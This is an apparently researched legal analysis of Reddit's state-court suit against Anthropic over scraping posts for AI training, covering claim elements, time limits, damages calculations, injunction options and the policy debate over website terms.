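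A delay of more than 90 days would be unusual, because California's constitution stops a judge's salary if a matter remains undecided for longer than that after the parties submit it. If they submitted the demurrer at the end of the hearing, the 90 days ran out on 10 November. Judge Kahn may have ruled by then without the result becoming widely known, or he may have asked for more briefs, which would have delayed the start of the 90 days.

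The ruling could take several forms, and the right to appeal depends on which one he chooses.

| Judge Kahn's decision | What happens next | Can the losing side appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the demurrer | Anthropic answers the complaint and the case continues | Not yet, though Anthropic can ask an appeal court to step in early |
| Accept it but allow changes | Reddit can file a revised complaint | Not yet |
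| Accept it for some claims without allowing changes | The remaining claims continue | Reddit usually has to wait until the whole case ends |
| Accept it for every claim without allowing changes | The court dismisses the case | Yes, Reddit can appeal |

California judges usually let a plaintiff revise a complaint if the revision has a reasonable chance of fixing the problem. Reddit could add detail about server costs, warnings to Anthropic or particular deleted posts. More facts wouldn't help if the judge thought the claim itself was equivalent to a copyright claim.

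Appeals would go through the California courts, not the Ninth Circuit. The US Supreme Court could review the state courts' final decision on copyright preemption, because that is a question of federal law, but it takes very few cases. Crowell & Moring expect other plaintiffs to bring similar claims in state courts, so state appeal judges, who rarely handle copyright disputes, could define many of the limits of copyright preemption.

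### The argument over Anthropic's records

In September and October 2026, the companies reportedly disputed which of Reddit's lawyers and experts could see Anthropic's records and how to treat the names of Anthropic's datasets. The court listed a hearing for 1 October, but no outcome has come to light. The dispute doesn't show whether Judge Kahn had decided the demurrer, because California lets parties begin exchanging evidence while one is pending.

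Companies usually settle such questions with a protective order, which limits who may see confidential documents and what they may do with them. California law lets a judge order that a party disclose trade secrets only to certain people or only in a certain way. The strictest orders commonly restrict documents to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the other company's employees never see them.

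Whether Reddit's in-house lawyers should have access depends largely on their other duties. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's trade secrets. He also advised his employer on contracts and marketing, and the court thought he would struggle to keep what he learned out of that advice. A Reddit lawyer who negotiates data licences would be in a similar position. If she learned which forum data Anthropic valued most, she would find it hard to ignore that when negotiating a price with another developer.

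Shutting out every Reddit employee would also create a problem, because outside lawyers may not recognize a Reddit export from its file structure, while someone who works with the site's data every day might recognize it at once. Experts could help, but those who understand how large models are trained often advise or work for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic would want a chance to object to particular experts, and Reddit might not want to reveal whom it is consulting.

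A dataset's name can reveal where its text came from and how a developer chose it. Reddit would learn far more from a hypothetical file called "reddit_top_replies_2023" than from one called "Dataset 14". Reddit needs to trace its posts from a bot visit to a dataset and then to a version of Claude, and meaningful names would make that much easier.

A full list could expose Anthropic's methods to competitors and identify other websites whose owners might sue. Anthropic knows that risk from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors won a $1.5 billion settlement over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A protective order can stop Reddit from passing the names to other potential plaintiffs. But California's sealing rules are stricter once a party relies on a document at trial or to win a ruling on the merits, so names that stay confidential during the exchange of evidence could become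 public later.

Reddit also has confidential information to protect. It says Anthropic's conduct cost it licence fees, and Anthropic will want to see Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI to test the claimed amount. Those contracts would show Anthropic what two of its main competitors pay for data. If Reddit persuades the court to let in-house lawyers see confidential records, it may have to give Anthropic's lawyers similar access.

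No trial date is known either. California generally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it. That would put the deadline in June 2030, but the roughly nine months the case spent in federal court shouldn't count, so Reddit has until about early 2031. The deadline could move later if the companies agree to extend it or the court pauses the case again.

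## What must Reddit prove to win, and what defences does Anthropic have?

To win, Reddit needs to prove only one of its five claims, by showing that each element of that claim is more likely true than not. How much it would win is harder to determine. Reddit may have spent about $30 serving the alleged bot visits, while a licence costs about $60 million a year, so the value of the case depends mostly on whether a court will award the licence fee.

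Copyright preemption, which Anthropic has raised again in San Francisco, could defeat any of the claims. In its June 2026 demurrer, Anthropic also argues that Reddit has not alleged enough facts, according to MLex. The table lists the other obstacles Reddit faces under California law. The dates count back from 4 June 2025, when Reddit sued.

| Claim | Hardest thing to prove | Time limit | Covers acts since | Main remedy |
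|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | That Anthropic agreed to the terms, and that breaking them cost Reddit a licence fee | 4 years | June 2021 | Damages |
| Unjust enrichment | That Anthropic gained at Reddit's expense | Usually 2 years | June 2023 | Restitution |
| Trespass to chattels | That the bots impaired Reddit's servers or threatened to | 3 years | June 2022 | Damages for the impairment, injunction |
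| Tortious interference with contract | That Anthropic disrupted a promise Reddit had made to its users | 2 years | June 2023 | Damages |
| Unfair competition | That Anthropic holds money or property that belongs to Reddit | 4 years | June 2021 | Restitution, injunction |

The Star reported that Reddit asked for unspecified restitution, punitive damages and an injunction against commercial use of its content. Expert Institute also lists disgorgement, which would make Anthropic hand over profits, and specific performance, an order to do what a contract requires.

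### Breach of contract

Reddit must prove that a contract existed, that Reddit kept its side, that Anthropic broke it, and that Reddit lost something as a result. The parties dispute whether Anthropic ever agreed to the User Agreement. If it did, Reddit should be able to prove the breach fairly easily from accurate server logs, but the loss is harder to prove.

Contract damages are supposed to put Reddit where it would have been if Anthropic had kept its promise. But Anthropic could have kept its promise by staying away from the site, and then Reddit would have earned nothing from Anthropic. So to recover a licence fee, Reddit has to show that Anthropic would have bought a licence if it couldn't scrape.

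Reddit's allegation that Anthropic refused to negotiate makes Anthropic look bad, but it also helps Anthropic by suggesting that it didn't want a licence. Reddit can answer that Anthropic refused because it was already getting the posts for free, and that Google and OpenAI both paid. The New York judge in Reddit's other case found a similar argument about Perplexity plausible, as Loeb & Loeb report, but Reddit would need evidence of it at trial.

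Anthropic has two further arguments about the amount of damages. A party that breaks a contract owes only for losses that were foreseeable when the parties made it. A lost AI licence was easy to foresee after Reddit's deal with Google in early 2024, but much harder to foresee in 2021. Reddit also can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, for example by blocking bots it had already identified. Reddit alleges that the bots got around its limits. That would be a good answer if Reddit can prove it.

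If Reddit proves a breach but no measurable loss, California law allows nominal damages, which could be a dollar. It doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract, even if the breach was deliberate.

### Unjust enrichment

California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a claim at all. In *Melchior v. New Line Productions* (2003), an appeal court said it isn't, and that the phrase just describes the result of not making restitution. Other courts treat it as a claim with its own elements, which are that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at somebody else's expense. Many judges avoid the dispute by treating the claim as one for restitution under an implied contract, so the name alone probably won't defeat Reddit's claim.

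Reddit pleaded this claim as an alternative to its contract claim because it can't win on both. A court won't imply a contract on a subject that an enforceable contract already covers.

Reddit will have difficulty proving that Anthropic gained "at somebody else's expense". Users wrote the posts and own them, and Reddit still had every post after Anthropic copied it. In its motion to remand, Reddit cites the cost of its platform, but it would have paid that even if Anthropic had copied nothing.

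According to MediaPost, the complaint demands restitution of what Anthropic gained. The simplest measure is the licence fee Anthropic saved. A court can also make a deliberate wrongdoer give up profits, but only those that came from the wrongdoing. If Anthropic had gained $10 billion from Claude, each percentage point that Reddit could trace to its posts would be worth $100 million. Reddit hasn't said how it would trace any of Anthropic's gains to its posts.

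### Trespass to chattels

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to thousands of Intel employees, criticizing how the company treated its staff. Intel told him in writing to stop, but he continued, using different computers to get past its filters. Intel dropped its claim for damages and asked only for a court order to stop him.

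Intel lost. The court held that electronic contact is a trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs how it works, or threatens to do either. Intel's staff had wasted time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the computers had worked as Intel intended. The court also rejected Intel's argument that it needed no proof of harm because it wanted only an injunction.

Hamidi ignored a demand to stop and evaded a block, two of the facts that make Anthropic look worst, but neither made him liable. Judge Thompson relied on Anthropic's alleged evasion when she found that copyright law did not displace the trespass claim, but evasion won't prove the claim itself.

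The court also discussed a scraping case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a federal judge stopped a company from sending a robot to eBay about 100,000 times a day. Those visits made up between 1% and 2% of the requests eBay received, but the judge worried that other companies would do the same and slow the site down. Reddit follows this reasoning in its motion, warning of damage if the visits are "continued or replicated unchecked". But Reddit alleges a little over 100,000 visits in total, about as many as the robot made to eBay in a day.

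Later decisions have not loosened the rule. In *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), investigators allegedly broke into a document system almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 legal files. Two people whose files were copied sued for trespass to chattels. They conceded that the system and the files were undamaged, but argued that the loss of privacy was harm enough. The California Court of Appeal dismissed the claim on a demurrer. So copying private documents after a break-in isn't trespass to chattels in California if the computers keep working, and copying public posts is surely no worse.

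Reddit has one good way to distinguish its case from Intel's. The Supreme Court of California noted that Intel had no evidence that the emails added any marginal cost to running its computers, whereas each page Reddit sends to a bot adds to its delivery bill. Anthropic will reply that a slightly larger bill doesn't show that the servers were impaired. Reddit also alleges reduced server capacity, which may be enough to survive a demurrer, but at trial it would need measurements.

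Even if Reddit wins, it might recover very little. An owner can recover only the actual damage from the impairment of its property or the loss of its use. Reddit could also seek punitive damages for a tort if it has clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. But the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, which would be $270 on damages of $30. Courts can go higher when very bad conduct causes a small loss, but not by enough to match a licence fee.

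### Tortious interference with contract

Reddit must show that it had valid contracts with its users, that Anthropic knew of them, that Anthropic acted intentionally to disrupt them, that it did disrupt them, and that Reddit suffered a loss.

Reddit shouldn't find it difficult to prove that Anthropic knew about the contracts. Any company that runs a crawler knows that large websites have terms and privacy policies, and Reddit says it told Anthropic about its own. Intent is harder to prove, because Anthropic presumably wanted text and didn't care about Reddit's relationship with its users. But California law also lets Reddit prove intent by showing that Anthropic knew disruption was substantially certain. A warning that explained the deletion system would help Reddit a great deal in showing this.

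An interference claim does not require a broken contract. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), the Supreme Court of California accepted that making the plaintiff's own performance more expensive or burdensome can be enough. This helps Reddit, which complains that Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its own promises.

Reddit still has to identify a promise that became harder to keep. In its motion, Reddit says it promised to protect users' privacy under its Privacy Policy, to give them meaningful control over their content, and to impose safeguards when it licenses that content to others. Anthropic isn't a licensee, so it can't have made Reddit break the licensing promise. If "control" means only that Reddit will take a deleted post off its own site, Reddit can keep that promise whatever Anthropic has stored. Reddit needs a court to read the promise more broadly, as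 covering copies that outsiders took without permission, which would be a surprising promise for a public website to make.

Reddit also lists Anthropic's failure to sign a licence among the wrongful acts in its interference claim, but companies are generally free to refuse to do business.

Anthropic might also rely on *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), in which the Supreme Court of California held that interfering with a contract either side can end at will is unlawful only if the defendant did something independently wrongful. Anthropic could argue that this rule applies because Reddit's users can leave whenever they like. Reddit would point to the alleged trespass and the allegedly false statement about scraping as the wrongful acts, so a weak trespass claim could also weaken its interference claim.

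Most of the harm from retaining a deleted post falls on the user who deleted it, and users aren't parties to the suit. Reddit would have to show its own loss, such as users who stopped posting or staff time spent on the problem.

### Unfair competition

Under section 17200, a private plaintiff can get only restitution and an injunction, not damages. To sue, the plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Even a small delivery bill could be enough.

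Restitution means returning what the defendant took from the plaintiff. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if its client won a contract to sell radar to South Korea. It said a rival had won the contract with bribes and sexual favours. The Supreme Court of California held that the company could not recover the commission under section 17200, because it had never owned the money, and could not use the section to make the rival hand over its profits either.

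A licence fee that Anthropic never paid looks much like that commission. The delivery costs don't fit either, since Reddit paid them to its suppliers, not to Anthropic. So Reddit probably can't get a substantial sum from this claim, and the claim's real value is the injunction.

The fraud branch has another difficulty, because a plaintiff suing over a false statement generally has to show that it relied on the statement. Reddit would have to say what it did differently because Anthropic claimed to have stopped crawling, perhaps that it delayed blocking the bots or suing. That may be hard to show, since Reddit says its own logs were recording the visits all along.

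### Is the 2021 conduct out of time?

Reddit says the training began in December 2021, three and a half years before it sued. Its claims for unjust enrichment, trespass and interference are therefore too late unless something extended the time limit, but its contract and unfair competition claims are not.

The evidence from 2021 supports the expired claims better than those Reddit can still bring. Anthropic's use of the Pushshift archive mainly supports the unjust enrichment claim, and the two-year deadline for that claim passed in December 2023. The contract claim is still in time, but Reddit must show that Anthropic visited its site.

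California sometimes starts the limitations period only when the plaintiff had reason to discover the wrong, and courts have applied this rule even to contract claims when the breach happened in secret. Reddit could argue that it had no way to see what was in Anthropic's datasets. But Anthropic published a paper in December 2021 that named the subreddits it had used, so the argument would be weak for that dataset. It might be stronger for datasets that Anthropic never described.

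The alleged visits after July 2024 fall within the time limit for every claim. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a customer said Canon had repeatedly charged him for test copies on machines he leased. The Supreme Court of California treated each charge as a separate wrong with its own time limit, so he could sue over the recent ones even if the first were too old. By that reasoning, each bot visit could be a new breach. Reddit could argue the same about each new version of Claude trained on old posts, though a court may see later training as a continuing effect of the first copy.

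Anthropic is likely to use these limits. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic relied on the three-year limit on copyright claims against authors who opted out of its settlement over pirated books.

### What 100,000 page requests are worth

Assume each request delivered 3 megabytes and Reddit pays 10 cents per gigabyte. Both figures are probably too high, since a bot collecting text can skip images and a company of Reddit's size should get a discount.

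100,000 requests × 3 megabytes = 300 gigabytes

300 gigabytes × $0.10 = $30

Even if the pages were ten times larger and the price ten times higher, the cost would be $3,000. Google's reported fee of $60 million a year is two million times the original estimate of $30.

There are several amounts in between, and each answers a different question about what Reddit lost.

| Measure of loss | Calculation | Amount |
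|---|---|---|
| Reddit's 2023 price for API access | 100,000 requests at 24 cents per 1,000 | $24 |
| Cost of delivering the pages | 300 gigabytes at 10 cents | $30 |
| A share of a one-year licence | 10 million comments out of 10 billion, or 0.1% of $60 million | $60,000 |
| A full licence from July 2024 to June 2025 | 11 months at $60 million a year | $55 million |

The share in the third row is based on rough guesses that each request returned 100 comments and that the site holds 10 billion posts and comments. The share would be larger if Anthropic took more before July 2024.

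Reddit would object to the third row because it doesn't sell partial licences. A developer gets access to everything, however little it uses, or gets nothing. Anthropic would object to the fourth row because Google's fee also buys a live feed, regular data transfers and deletion notices, none of which Anthropic received. Both objections are reasonable. An award could be well below $55 million and still be thousands of times the delivery cost.

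### Why a lost licence looks like copyright

The $24 in the first row is what Reddit actually charged app developers for answering that many requests. Reddit would say that an AI company needs a separate permission, to train on the posts and sell the result, and that this permission costs millions. If so, nearly all the money in the case is the price of permission to copy and use text. Copyright owners commonly measure their losses the same way, by what the infringer would have paid for a licence.

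Reddit's claim therefore becomes harder to distinguish from a copyright claim as Reddit asks for more money. A claim for $30 of bandwidth would plainly concern Reddit's servers, which copyright law doesn't cover, but if Reddit sues for $55 million in licence fees, Anthropic can argue that Reddit is collecting royalties on posts that belong to its users.

That doesn't settle preemption, because a contract claim requires a contract whatever the damages are. But a judge who is unsure about the User Agreement's ban on commercial use may be less willing to enforce it after seeing how much Reddit seeks in damages. The judge could also let the contract claim proceed and limit the damages to losses from Anthropic's access.

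Licence-based awards can also fail for lack of proof. A jury awarded Oracle $1.3 billion as the price of a hypothetical licence for software that an SAP subsidiary had copied. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that the figure was too speculative, because Oracle had no comparable licences to show what such a deal would cost. Reddit has stronger evidence because it has actual contracts with Google and OpenAI.

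### Why fair use is no answer to a contract claim

Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". This limits what copyright owners can forbid, but it doesn't cancel promises people have made. Suppose a journalist signs a confidentiality agreement to see a company's internal memo, then quotes two sentences from it. The quotation might well be fair use, but the company could still sue her for breaking the agreement.

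Reddit's motion cites a software case, *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Baystate reverse-engineered a rival's program, which the licence forbade. A federal appeals court upheld the contract claim even though copyright law can permit reverse engineering.

Reddit dismisses fair use as a defence to "a hypothetical claim that Reddit never alleged". Reddit is right if there is a contract and copyright law doesn't displace it. Anthropic can still rely on fair use indirectly, through conflict preemption, as Judge Alsup did when he objected to X's terms.

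The fair use defence isn't certain to succeed even in copyright cases. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair use arguments "slippery".

### What *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided

Judge Alsup also decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025, he ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

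That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, and it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement received preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Anthropic's bid to dismiss music labels' AI copyright suit* (2025).

Reddit filed its motion to remand two months after the *Bartz* ruling. Its comparison with stealing from a bookshop draws the same distinction between how a company gets a text and what it then does with it, though the motion doesn't list *Bartz* among its authorities. The distinction lets Reddit accept everything Judge Alsup said in favour of training and still object to the scraping.

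The comparison with *Bartz* is weak because the cases differ in what would make the acquisition wrongful. The authors in *Bartz* owned the copyright in their books, and the pirate libraries had no right to offer them. Reddit doesn't own the posts, and its servers sent them to anyone who requested them, including, if Reddit's logs are accurate, Anthropic's bots. A closer comparison is a shop that lets people read for free but has a sign forbidding photography. Whether someone who ignores the sign owes the shop money depends on whether they agreed to it, and agreement was not at issue in *Bartz*.

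Reddit also can't threaten Anthropic with damages on the scale the authors could. They could seek up to $150,000 per book in statutory damages, for a theoretical maximum of $75 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled after winning on training.

### What could an injunction require?

A court could order Anthropic to keep its bots off Reddit, delete the posts it has stored, leave them out of future training, or withdraw models already trained on them. The first order would be the easiest for Reddit to get and perhaps the least useful. A judge may find it unnecessary if Anthropic has stopped crawling and seems unlikely to start again.

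Deleting stored posts is practical if Anthropic's records show where its text came from. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models. A court ordering deletion in this case would also have to specify which copies the order covers, since Reddit posts circulate in archives such as Common Crawl. A contract about visiting Reddit's site gives Reddit little basis for controlling the archived copies.

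Removing posts from a trained model is much harder. Training on a post slightly adjusts a very large number of values, which billions of other passages also adjust, so there is no one place where an engineer could find the post and erase it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods meant to remove the influence of particular data, but checking that they worked is difficult. A filter can stop Claude from repeating a post, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The only sure remedy is to train a new model without the posts.

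Regulators have sometimes demanded that companies delete their models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled with the US Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But Everalbum consented, and its models were made specifically for those pictures. A judge would have to weigh the cost of withdrawing Claude, and the disruption to its customers, against a loss to Reddit that money could probably cover. The injunction Reddit requested, against any commercial use of its content, might be broad enough to require withdrawing Claude, but such an order would be hard to justify if Reddit posts were a small part of the training data.

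An order to honour deletions would be more proportionate and would fit Reddit's argument about privacy. But Anthropic would need to know which posts users had deleted, and Reddit sends deletion notices only to licensees. The court would have to make Reddit share the notices with Anthropic, which doesn't pay Reddit, or let Anthropic's bots back onto the site to check.

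## Should a website's terms be able to control the copying of public posts?

Most people in this debate accept that a website may protect its servers and that users should be able to delete their posts. They disagree about whether a company that hosts public posts may also decide who copies them and charge for permission. That power is the hardest to justify because it gives Reddit something close to copyright in text it did not write.

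### The case for enforcing the terms

Platforms' first argument is cost. Reddit has spent tens of millions of dollars over several years on systems to stop scraping, according to a New York Times report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). That sum covers defences against all scrapers, and some of it presumably protects licence income rather than servers. Still, it shows that it isn't cheap for a site to block bots itself.

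VerticalScope, a Canadian company with more than 1,200 online forums, makes a broader argument in its suit against OpenAI. According to its *Statement of Claim* (2026), revenue from its sites pays for hosting, security and staff, and ChatGPT draws visitors away by giving them the forums' content directly. If so, scraping can hurt a forum even when the bots don't strain its servers.

The best academic defence of these terms is that they help keep pages open to readers. In *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), the business law teacher David Atkinson points out that people publish freely for many reasons, such as selling adverts, building a reputation or meeting others who share a hobby. None of these implies that they welcome bots. If the law doesn't let them allow reading while forbidding scraping, he expects more of them to put their pages behind a log-in, where search engines can't easily find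 them.

Atkinson's reasoning also supports Reddit's argument that Anthropic had notice of the User Agreement because its bots scraped it. He considers owners responsible for whatever their bots do. He thinks an owner should have actual notice once the bot copies the page with the terms, just as a person would after opening the page, since people are bound even by terms they don't understand. An owner who programmed the bot to skip the terms would have to know that terms existed.

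Atkinson is right about responsibility but less convincing about agreement. A person who reads the terms can leave, but a crawler may have copied the whole site before anyone at the company could decide whether to accept them. The rule would also reach well beyond AI, since Atkinson says his analysis applies to scraping for any purpose. He proposes an exemption for nonprofits that mainly do scientific research.

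### A private right without copyright's limits

AI developers object that website terms needn't have the limits that copyright has. Copyright doesn't protect facts, and it allows fair use and eventually expires. Reddit's ban on scraping covers a list of bus times as well as a short story, and it has no end date. Judge Alsup made much the same objection to X's terms in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, objects to limits "buried in terms of service" and says they would turn learning from a public good into "a fragmented privilege". The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, adds that models trained only on licensed archives and journals would perform poorly on informal language, regional dialects and niche subjects. That is a good reason to include Reddit's posts in training data, but a weaker reason to let Anthropic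 have them free, because Reddit sells licences to that kind of text.

Some writers who favour copyright owners agree with the developers about how powerful the terms could be. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement in AI training, argues that terms can block access to the data and so make a copyright defence "moot". It cites *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), in which the airline tried to stop a price-comparison site from taking its flight data. The European Union's top court held that EU limits on contracts about protected databases did not apply to unprotected ones, so Ryanair had more freedom to restrict its data by contract than if it had held a database right. Reddit could similarly end up with more control over the posts than the people who wrote them have.

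In the United States, the answer may depend on where a website sues, since the appeals courts disagree about whether copyright law preempts contract claims. Atkinson counts five circuits where it never does, though "never" seems too strong for the Seventh Circuit after *ProCD*. Even so, the same term could be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York. Atkinson also warns that claims for lost revenue are the most likely to be preempted, and Reddit is mostly seeking lost licence fees.

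An essay in Tech Policy Press suggests that courts should stop non-negotiated contracts from interfering with fair use. This would not affect Reddit's negotiated deal with Google, but it would weaken the non-negotiated User Agreement. That agreement also contains Reddit's rules against overloading its servers, which few people would want to become unenforceable. It would be better to consider what a term controls than whether the parties negotiated it.

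The developers' position is also awkward because they rely on such terms themselves. Anthropic's May 2024 consumer terms banned scraping its services and using them to train competing models. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had terms, the overwhelming majority of which gave the provider a licence to whatever users submitted. A developer can say that its customers open an account and accept the terms, while a crawler accepts nothing. That answers the question of agreement, but if private terms shouldn't control copying that copyright law permits, they shouldn't do so even when a customer has accepted them.

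### Search engines, archives and research

Open-internet advocates worry more about other users of bots than about Anthropic. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick warned that a win for Reddit in its other suit, against Perplexity and SerpApi, would "break how search engines, archives, and the web itself operate". Perplexity finds Reddit threads and links to them, as a search engine does, and Masnick argued that building on other people's sites has always been part of the open web. He accepted that scrapers can burden a site but thought there were often technical ways to deal with that.

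Only part of his argument applies to the Anthropic case. Reddit makes no DMCA claim there, and a model trained on a thread doesn't ordinarily send readers back to it. His objection that Reddit doesn't own the posts applies to both suits. The contract claim also creates a separate risk, because the User Agreement bans scraping without written consent, whatever the purpose. A court that enforced the ban against Anthropic would have no obvious basis in the text for exempting a historian.

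The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fears that proposed technical standards would give website owners "veto power" over useful work. Its examples are journalists investigating discrimination, researchers looking for security flaws, price-comparison sites and tools for people with disabilities (EFF, 2026). One proposal would let websites state their wishes about AI in robots.txt. Another would make bots prove their identity cryptographically, so that a site could admit only those on an approved list. EFF concedes that AI bots can slow websites or knock them offline. Its criticism is aimed at the proposed standards, not Reddit's suit.

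Enforceable terms could create a similar veto through the courts. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) says that treating machine-readable instructions as legal barriers would give private parties "unlimited power" to restrict speech. A contract gives them less power than that, because it binds only people who agreed to it and doesn't stop a stranger from quoting a post. But a small archive may stop collecting when it receives a lawyer's letter, even if it would have won in court.

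Refusing to enforce the terms wouldn't necessarily help archives either. Reddit used a technical block to keep the Wayback Machine out of most of its site, which didn't require a court's permission. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI*, a reprinted EFF essay, warns that large parts of the web's history could vanish if major publishers do the same.

### Who speaks for the users?

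Reddit's users gave it permission to license their posts, but probably few of them thought about it. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. The permission is also all or nothing, so someone who wants to help strangers repair bicycles but not to train chatbots can't allow only the first use.

Some creators object to how their own platform uses their work. On 20 August 2026, a creator on the livestreaming site Twitch filed a class action against Twitch and its owner, Amazon. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit alleges that Twitch spent about two years feeding streams, chat logs and clips into Amazon's video models without the creators' consent. The allegation is unproven, but it casts doubt on the idea that a platform naturally represents the people who post there.

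The platforms can reply that nobody else can make a deal. VerticalScope's forums have 70 million registered users and more than 2.3 billion posts, and no developer could bargain with each user. Having one seller makes a market possible, but an agent selling on behalf of millions of people would normally pass most of the money on to them and follow their instructions, and Reddit's licence from its users requires neither.

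Defeating the User Agreement wouldn't give users a say in who copies their posts. Anthropic didn't ask them either, and if Reddit loses, developers could take the posts without paying anyone, unless users brought their own copyright claims. A user who objects to both companies has little reason to care which one wins, except for how the result affects the deletion of their posts.

### Can deletion work without control of access?

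Reddit has a good reason to send deletion notices only to companies that have promised to act on them. If it instead published a list of deleted posts so that all developers could check their data against it, anyone with an old copy of the site could use the list to find what people most wanted to hide.

The need to honour deletions is an argument for a contract, but not for a fee of $60 million a year. Reddit could let any developer connect to the Compliance API in exchange for a promise to honour deletions, and negotiate the right to train on posts separately. Reddit might object that this would help companies that scraped its posts, but its users would still be better off than they are now.

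Privacy law can also give people some control over their public posts. In the European Union, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, even if they posted it publicly themselves. California's main privacy statute generally excludes information that people made public themselves, so Reddit's contracts provide protection that the statute does not. Automatic notices also work better than individual requests, because a user may not know which companies hold a post, and a company may not be able to connect a pseudonym to the person asking.

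The Decoder reports that Reddit's complaint demands the deletion of all models and datasets containing its content. The demand covers posts that their authors are happy to leave up, so privacy can't be the whole reason for it.

### How much would close, and who could pay?

Websites restricted AI crawlers quickly once chatbots became popular. Atkinson quotes a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that examined C4, a large collection of web text often used for training. In the year from 2023 to 2024, sites placed more than 5% of its text fully off limits, mainly through robots.txt. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

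A developer that obeyed robots.txt but ignored the terms would lose about 5% of the text. If courts made it obey the terms as well, it could lose about 45%. That is an upper limit because a site must still show that the developer agreed to its terms. The study stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover restrictions added since.

Atkinson sees the surge as a revolt against AI scraping, and the timing supports him: websites restricted access while courts were enforcing their terms only loosely. But being able to sue would not necessarily lead them to restore access. Reddit, for example, blocked the Wayback Machine two months after suing Anthropic.

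EFF fears that researchers, archivists and startups couldn't afford to pay for access, though it doesn't name any that a site has already priced out. Reddit's prices suggest that many startups could afford to download the posts but not to license them for AI training. If Reddit has 10 billion posts and comments and each request returns 100, as guessed earlier, downloading everything at the 2023 API price would cost $24,000. The reported price of a licence that includes AI training is 2,500 times as high. Academics also lost a free source when Reddit cut off Pushshift.

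Small developers can try to avoid the problem by using other text. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which assembled a training collection meant to be free of copyright problems, treats website terms as a separate legal risk that could remain even if training is fair use. Text chosen this way is safer, but it can't replace the arguments millions of people have online about everyday subjects such as cars and marriage.

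EU copyright law already makes a distinction close to the one Atkinson wants. Research organizations may mine text they can lawfully access, and a contract can't take that right away, but copyright owners can opt out of commercial mining. Such an exemption needs a rule about passing the data on. Otherwise, companies could get posts from an exempt group without scraping them, much as Anthropic's 2021 datasets came largely from archives that others had collected.

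### Have other platforms filed similar suits?

No American platform is known to have followed Reddit in suing an AI company only under state law since the March 2026 ruling, though a filing in a county court could easily go unnoticed. Before the ruling, the lawyer Vivek Jayaram told Bloomberg Government that a win for Reddit could "embolden" platforms to bring such claims. In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that tracks AI litigation, listed two other scraping suits without copyright claims, brought against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media. Both centre on competition law and predate the ruling.

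Many scraping plaintiffs have turned to the DMCA. *Alternative Data*, by the law firm ZwillGen, reports that YouTube creators sued the chipmaker Nvidia about a month after Reddit sued SerpApi, that Google sued SerpApi a few weeks later, and that more cases followed in early 2026. A DMCA claim avoids the preemption problem, and Reddit's partial win in New York makes such claims more attractive.

The closest later suit is VerticalScope's against OpenAI, filed in Ontario on 26 May 2026. Like Reddit's suit against Anthropic, it alleges breach of terms of use and unjust enrichment, but it adds copyright infringement and circumvention of technical barriers. VerticalScope claims infringement only for the articles and reviews it owns, and relies on the other claims for its users' posts. An Ontario court can hear all these claims together, so VerticalScope could include copyright and still stay in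 the court it chose.

*VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content* (Mach, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models are "grounded in the principles of fair use". Canada has a narrower defence, fair dealing, and neither is a direct defence to a contract claim.

A Canadian precedent helps VerticalScope more than Judge Thompson's ruling does. In 2025, an Ontario court decided that it could hear a suit by news publishers against OpenAI. According to Sookman (2025), the court found a "good arguable case" that the publishers' terms bound OpenAI and that scraping broke them. That is a low standard, used only to decide whether the case could go ahead in Ontario. The court relied on an earlier British Columbia case, in which the estate agency Century 21 sued a property search site for breaching the terms of Century 21's website. Century 21 won its contract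 claim and received $1,000.
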